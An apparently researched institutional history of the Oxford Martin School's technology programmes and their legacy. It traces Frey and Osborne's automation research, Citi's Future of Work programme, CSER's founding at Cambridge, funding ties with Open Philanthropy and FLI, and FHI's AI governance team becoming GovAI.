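Frey and Osborne kept most of the framework from their 2013 paper. Writing for the University of Oxford, they expected the obstacles it described to keep limiting automation unless there were major breakthroughs. Frey told Fortune (2023) that generative AI was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". These judgements were about GPT-4 and other models of the time, and are a poor guide to the limits of AI in 2026.

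Frey's more recent arguments are mostly about productivity. In an article listed on Social Europe's *Carl Benedikt Frey*, he argued in 2026 that AI would raise productivity less than computers had, because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. In November, he similarly told Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, not to expect miracles from AI.

### Citi's programme

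Citi, the global bank, funded the new programme. It already had a research partnership with the School, and their first joint report appeared in October 2014. The Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment was to study how technology changes companies and industries, why some places adapt better than others, and what this means for living standards and inequality. The School did not say how much Citi was paying.

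Citi's *Technology at Work* (February 2015) was the new programme's first report. It introduced Frey as the programme's co-director and "Oxford Martin Citi Fellow". The bank and the School turned the report into a series, and Citi's *Technology at Work v4.0* (2019) still cited the 47% figure.

By then the programme had a new name. The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) calls it the Programme on the Future of Work and traces it directly to the 2013 paper. The name probably changed not long before, since an October 2018 copy of Frey and Osborne's paper still had the old one on its cover. That cover named the Technology and Employment programme as the paper's publisher, though the programme did not exist in 2013.

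The programme still appears to be active. In August 2026 the Oxford Martin School's page *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work* described Citi's support in the present tense and listed a seventh *Technology at Work* report. Parts of the page are old, so it is imperfect evidence that Citi is still paying. But the School's page for Bostrom's programme states when that programme's grant ended, and the Future of Work page has no such notice. A 2026 speaker biography, IPE's *Carl Benedikt Frey*, also lists Frey as the current programme director and Citi Fellow. Recent publications include work on translators, privacy regulation and ageing populations.

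Citi's programme was a successor in a narrow sense. Frey and the economist Thor Berger had also been studying how new technology affects cities, and the Oxford Martin School counts that research among the older programme's work. The new programme's question about why some places adapt better clearly continues it. Citi's programme also took on Frey and Michael Osborne, who wrote the older programme's most famous paper. But the older programme had looked up to fifty years ahead and considered the risk of human extinction, while Citi's promised to help leaders manage changes in work and business.

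The AI risk research stayed with Bostrom and FHI, which found other funders. Citi did fund a sister programme whose stated questions include the dangers of "runaway" AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Technological and Economic Change*, but that programme's recent publications are about mobile networks, data regulation and cybersecurity. Osborne later moved closer to the older programme's concerns, and by 2023 he was directing the School's AI Governance Initiative.

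## The people who moved on: CSER, funders and AI governance at Oxford

Some of Frey and Bostrom's colleagues left Oxford. One helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and two went to work for Open Philanthropy. Newer arrivals at FHI built a team on AI governance, the study and design of the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. The case for counting these people as the programme's main legacy is fairly strong for Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the programme, but much weaker for most of the others.

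### Ó hÉigeartaigh and the start of CSER

The idea for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) came from outside the programme. According to the centre's *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, met in the back of a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011 and talked about global catastrophic risk. They then met Martin Rees, the astronomer who wrote *Our Final Century*, and the three founded the centre. That account does not mention the Oxford programme, although Ó hÉigeartaigh was on the anniversary panel.

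CSER's three founders all had other full-time jobs. Sandberg, who dates CSER's start to 2012, calls Ó hÉigeartaigh "instrumental in making it real", and Beckstead's notes from April 2014 support this. Apart from the founders, the only people then working on CSER were Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been giving it 30% of his time, and a Cambridge administrator who gave it a little time.

CSER had very little money. Tallinn had given £60,000 to start it, and some of that had already been spent on part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel, a website and workshops. A further £24,000 let Ó hÉigeartaigh increase his time at CSER to four days a week in Cambridge, leaving one day for FHI. CSER also had a promise of £50,000 a year, probably for three years, but needed another £20,000 a year to hire a postdoc. The European Research Council had narrowly rejected a large proposal. About two years after its founding,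 CSER had not started any research programme.

Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for £1.5m to £2m, enough for a full-time director, four postdocs and half an administrator for three years. He thought hiring a single postdoc would be a poor test of the idea. The money arrived, partly from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and the first postdocs at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started in September 2015, according to its *About us* page. By then Ó hÉigeartaigh had left Oxford. According to the CV he gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), he became CSER's executive director in October 2014 and gave up his FHI title the following April.

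Before the move, Oxford employed Ó hÉigeartaigh to manage the programme and FHI, while Tallinn's gift covered part of his time on CSER. It is unclear how Oxford divided its share of his salary between the programme's grant and FHI's other funds. The programme gave him, a geneticist, a job running a research group on existential risk and more than two years of practice at it, which very few other places could have done in 2011.

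Ó hÉigeartaigh took the Cambridge post somewhat reluctantly, after Bostrom encouraged him to. In 2015 he thought about resigning because he was too junior to set CSER's direction the way Bostrom set FHI's, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay.

In 2014, FHI was already claiming some credit for new centres at Cambridge and MIT (presumably CSER and FLI), which its members and associates had advised and supported. The centres appear in the list of FHI's recent achievements in Beckstead's notes. Ó hÉigeartaigh was working for both FHI and CSER at the time, so he was well placed to know the connection but also had a reason to overstate it.

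### The Leverhulme centre and the workshop on bad actors

At Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh kept involving Oxford in his projects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence credits him with helping to develop both that centre and SAIRC, the joint centre that FLI funded in 2015.

The Leverhulme centre was by far the bigger of the two. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave Cambridge £10m over ten years, more than eight times what the School had spent on the programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that the proposal was developed at CSER but the new centre would stand alone. Price would direct it from Cambridge, with Bostrom leading a branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan one at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell one at Berkeley. The grant would pay for about ten postdocs,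 who would cover a broader range of topics than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk, including nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the centre built on the work of FHI and FLI, and on Musk's donation. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), its director, Ian Goldin, also gave the School credit, calling it "an early supporter" of research on AI's long-term impacts. That is fair, since the School had paid for both FHI and the programme. But by 2015 CSER employed the man who developed the proposal, and the idea of a ten-year centre seems to have been Cambridge's. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the main benefit of the ten-year term would be that talented people could expect lasting careers in the subject. Neither CSER nor the programme had been able to offer that prospect.

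FHI and CSER ran several workshops together in 2016, including four days on policies for responsible AI development. Their best-known joint event was a SAIRC workshop in February 2017 on "bad actors", meaning governments, criminals or anyone else who might misuse AI on purpose. The new Leverhulme centre helped to organise it. FHI had confirmed participants from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. More than 30 experts came, according to FHI.

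The workshop led to a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its first author was Miles Brundage, who had co-chaired the workshop for FHI, and its second was Shahar Avin of CSER. Other authors included Jack Clark, Helen Toner and Dario Amodei. Sandberg calls the report influential. It was a new direction for FHI, which he notes had mostly studied dangers from AI systems themselves, without human malice. The programme's part in the report was fairly remote, since FLI's grant had paid for SAIRC and Brundage came to Oxford only after the School's grant had ended.

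### CSER in 2026

CSER is still running more than two years after FHI closed. Since 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also houses the Leverhulme centre. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, the institute recommended a $1m grant, and its support let CSER pay for a director for five years. CSER's leadership has changed a few times. Matthew Connelly was due to start as director in July 2023, but S.M. Amadae, an expert on nuclear security, took over in 2025.

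Under Amadae, CSER has worked a good deal on nuclear weapons. In 2026 it launched a free textbook and course on them with the University of Helsinki. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae warned of a new arms race and mentioned AI mainly as something that leaders with 15 minutes to decide might rely on too much. CSER had been moving beyond AI for years. The panel at the 2021 anniversary spent much of its time on pandemics and climate change.

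The closest thing at Cambridge to the programme's old interest in machine intelligence is AI: Futures and Responsibility, a project that CSER and the Leverhulme centre share and Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. The project covers the global risks and governance of advanced AI, and he also works on cooperation with researchers in China, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

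Cambridge also gave the field respectability that Oxford alone might not have. Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), named funding, talent and reputation as the three problems existential risk research faced in 2011. He thought its reputation had improved a lot by 2021, partly because a centre now had both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title. Lalitha Sundaram, one of the first postdocs, remembered worrying in her first week that outsiders would dismiss CSER as "flakey doom-mongering". Rees had been president of the Royal Society and Price held a Cambridge chair, which must have made CSER harder to dismiss, though the programme had no part in either man's career.

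### Dewey, Beckstead and the donors

Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead went from FHI to the organisation that later became FHI's largest funder. Neither was clearly paid from the School's grant, since Tamas funded Dewey's fellowship and it is unclear which of FHI's funds paid Beckstead.

Dewey's most important work for the field in those years may have been administrative. According to Open Philanthropy, he was "highly involved" in running FLI's grant round in 2015, while still a fellow at FHI, and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts at FLI. FLI relied entirely on volunteers, and Tamas's funding for Dewey ran until that summer, so the Oxford fellowship very likely supported him while he did this work, giving the programme a small part in the first big round of AI safety grants.

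It also created an awkward situation, because the largest award in that round went to a centre under Dewey's own director, Bostrom. Open Philanthropy published a list of the personal ties around its own contribution, and it is a long one:

- Beckstead took part in Open Philanthropy's decisions about the grant. He was a friend and former colleague of Dewey's, and still a research associate at FHI.
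- Five applicants worked for FHI or had done so, or were its research associates.
- Two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee.
- Two more came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California. Its former director had become an analyst at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then housed Open Philanthropy, and its current director shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts.

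None of this shows that anyone rigged the round. FLI's review panel chose the winners, and Howie Lempel did most of Open Philanthropy's first-round reading, with help from Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also criticised FLI publicly, for instance over rushed deadlines and poor communication with applicants. Its staff thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. But several of the people making that judgement had friends among the applicants, and the list of ties does not show who, if anyone, recused themselves when the Oxford proposals were considered.

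The same few people kept meeting as funders and grantees. By 2017 Dewey was the Open Philanthropy programme officer in charge of AI risk, as he said in a talk that year (transcript in Dewey 2017, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*). After he left, Open Philanthropy recommended $175,000 for his work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Beckstead investigated that grant. He had also investigated the general support for FHI described in Open Philanthropy (2017), the much larger awards of 2018, and a separate gift for FHI's work on AI governance.

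One former member of FHI made the case for most of the money Open Philanthropy gave it, though presumably more senior colleagues had to agree, so the grants were not several independent endorsements. His frank reservations in 2017 suggest that he wasn't just doing his old employer a favour. They also drew on knowledge an outsider would have struggled to get, such as how much time Bostrom gave to junior researchers. The grants are good evidence that someone who knew FHI well thought it worth funding, but weaker evidence of how it looked to people outside its circle.

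After working at FHI, Beckstead ran the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making venture. He later co-founded the Secure AI Project, which develops and campaigns for AI safety policies.

### AI governance at Oxford

FHI's work on AI governance grew out of SAIRC, and almost everyone who built it arrived after the programme's money had run out. In December 2015 FHI advertised three SAIRC fellowships, on AI safety, AI policy and AI strategy (Sandberg 2015, *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*). The policy fellow would assess "the socio-economic and strategic impacts of future technologies", which is very close to the subject of the fellowship the programme had advertised in 2012, but FLI's grant was now paying for the work.

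FHI hired Miles Brundage for the policy job in 2016. It also hired Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher who soon moved to DeepMind, for SAIRC. Brundage worked on a game-theoretic model of openness in AI, or how much developers should share with one another. This work followed directly from a paper Bostrom had finished that April. Brundage also went to Brussels to talk to European Commission officials.

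Bostrom recalls in Sandberg's report that Carrick Flynn came over with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. FHI made him a research project manager in 2016. He then set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group with Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist and FHI research associate. By the end of the year the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, according to FHI. Dafoe, Flynn and Bostrom also released a working paper on what policies for machine superintelligence should aim for.

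FHI said at the time that it was recruiting an international relations specialist "from a top US university". This was almost certainly Dafoe, who joined in 2017 and started the Governance of AI Program. Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320, which covered two research assistants and Dafoe's salary and relocation costs for the work in Oxford. It then recommended £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford for the same research. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* lists another $276,000. In total, the two donors gave about $1m for Dafoe's work, excluding the larger grants to FHI. None of it came from the programme, which had ended two years before he joined.

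Work on these ideas at Oxford began before the team existed. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race between AI developers, and found that if the winner takes everything, the competitors may put speed ahead of safety. Dafoe turned scattered work of this kind into a subject with a research agenda, which he published in 2018. That year his colleague Jeffrey Ding published a report on China's AI capabilities, which corrected some common misconceptions about China's competition with the US. Others proposed a "windfall clause", meant to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely if a private company made enormous profits from it. Sandberg says the team became FHI's largest.

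FHI mattered a great deal early on, but its AI governance work was still a modest part of what Open Philanthropy, its most sympathetic funder, was paying for. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a rough guess that less than 35% of FHI's 2018 awards supported AI governance, which would be less than £4.7m of the £13.4m maximum. It also lists 37 grants up to 2020 that Open Philanthropy made at least partly for AI governance. Six went to FHI or to Dafoe at Yale, and the rest went to recipients including Washington think tanks, other universities and OpenAI.

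In 2021 the team left Oxford University and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). This only partly fits Sandberg's greenhouse story. GovAI was strong enough to survive elsewhere, but he says it left to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. In 2024 he described it as one of the leading institutions in a field that had grown from his colleagues' small team into a worldwide network of think tanks and research institutes. Sandberg is hardly a neutral judge of former colleagues, but GovAI has outlasted the institute it came from.

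The programme is therefore linked to GovAI through Bostrom and the donors his book helped to attract, who funded Brundage and Dafoe. It deserves only a small share of the credit for GovAI, because so many other people's money and decisions came in between.

The Oxford Martin School has since returned to the subject with the AI Governance Initiative, which Osborne was directing by 2023. He links the initiative to the programme's research on automation.
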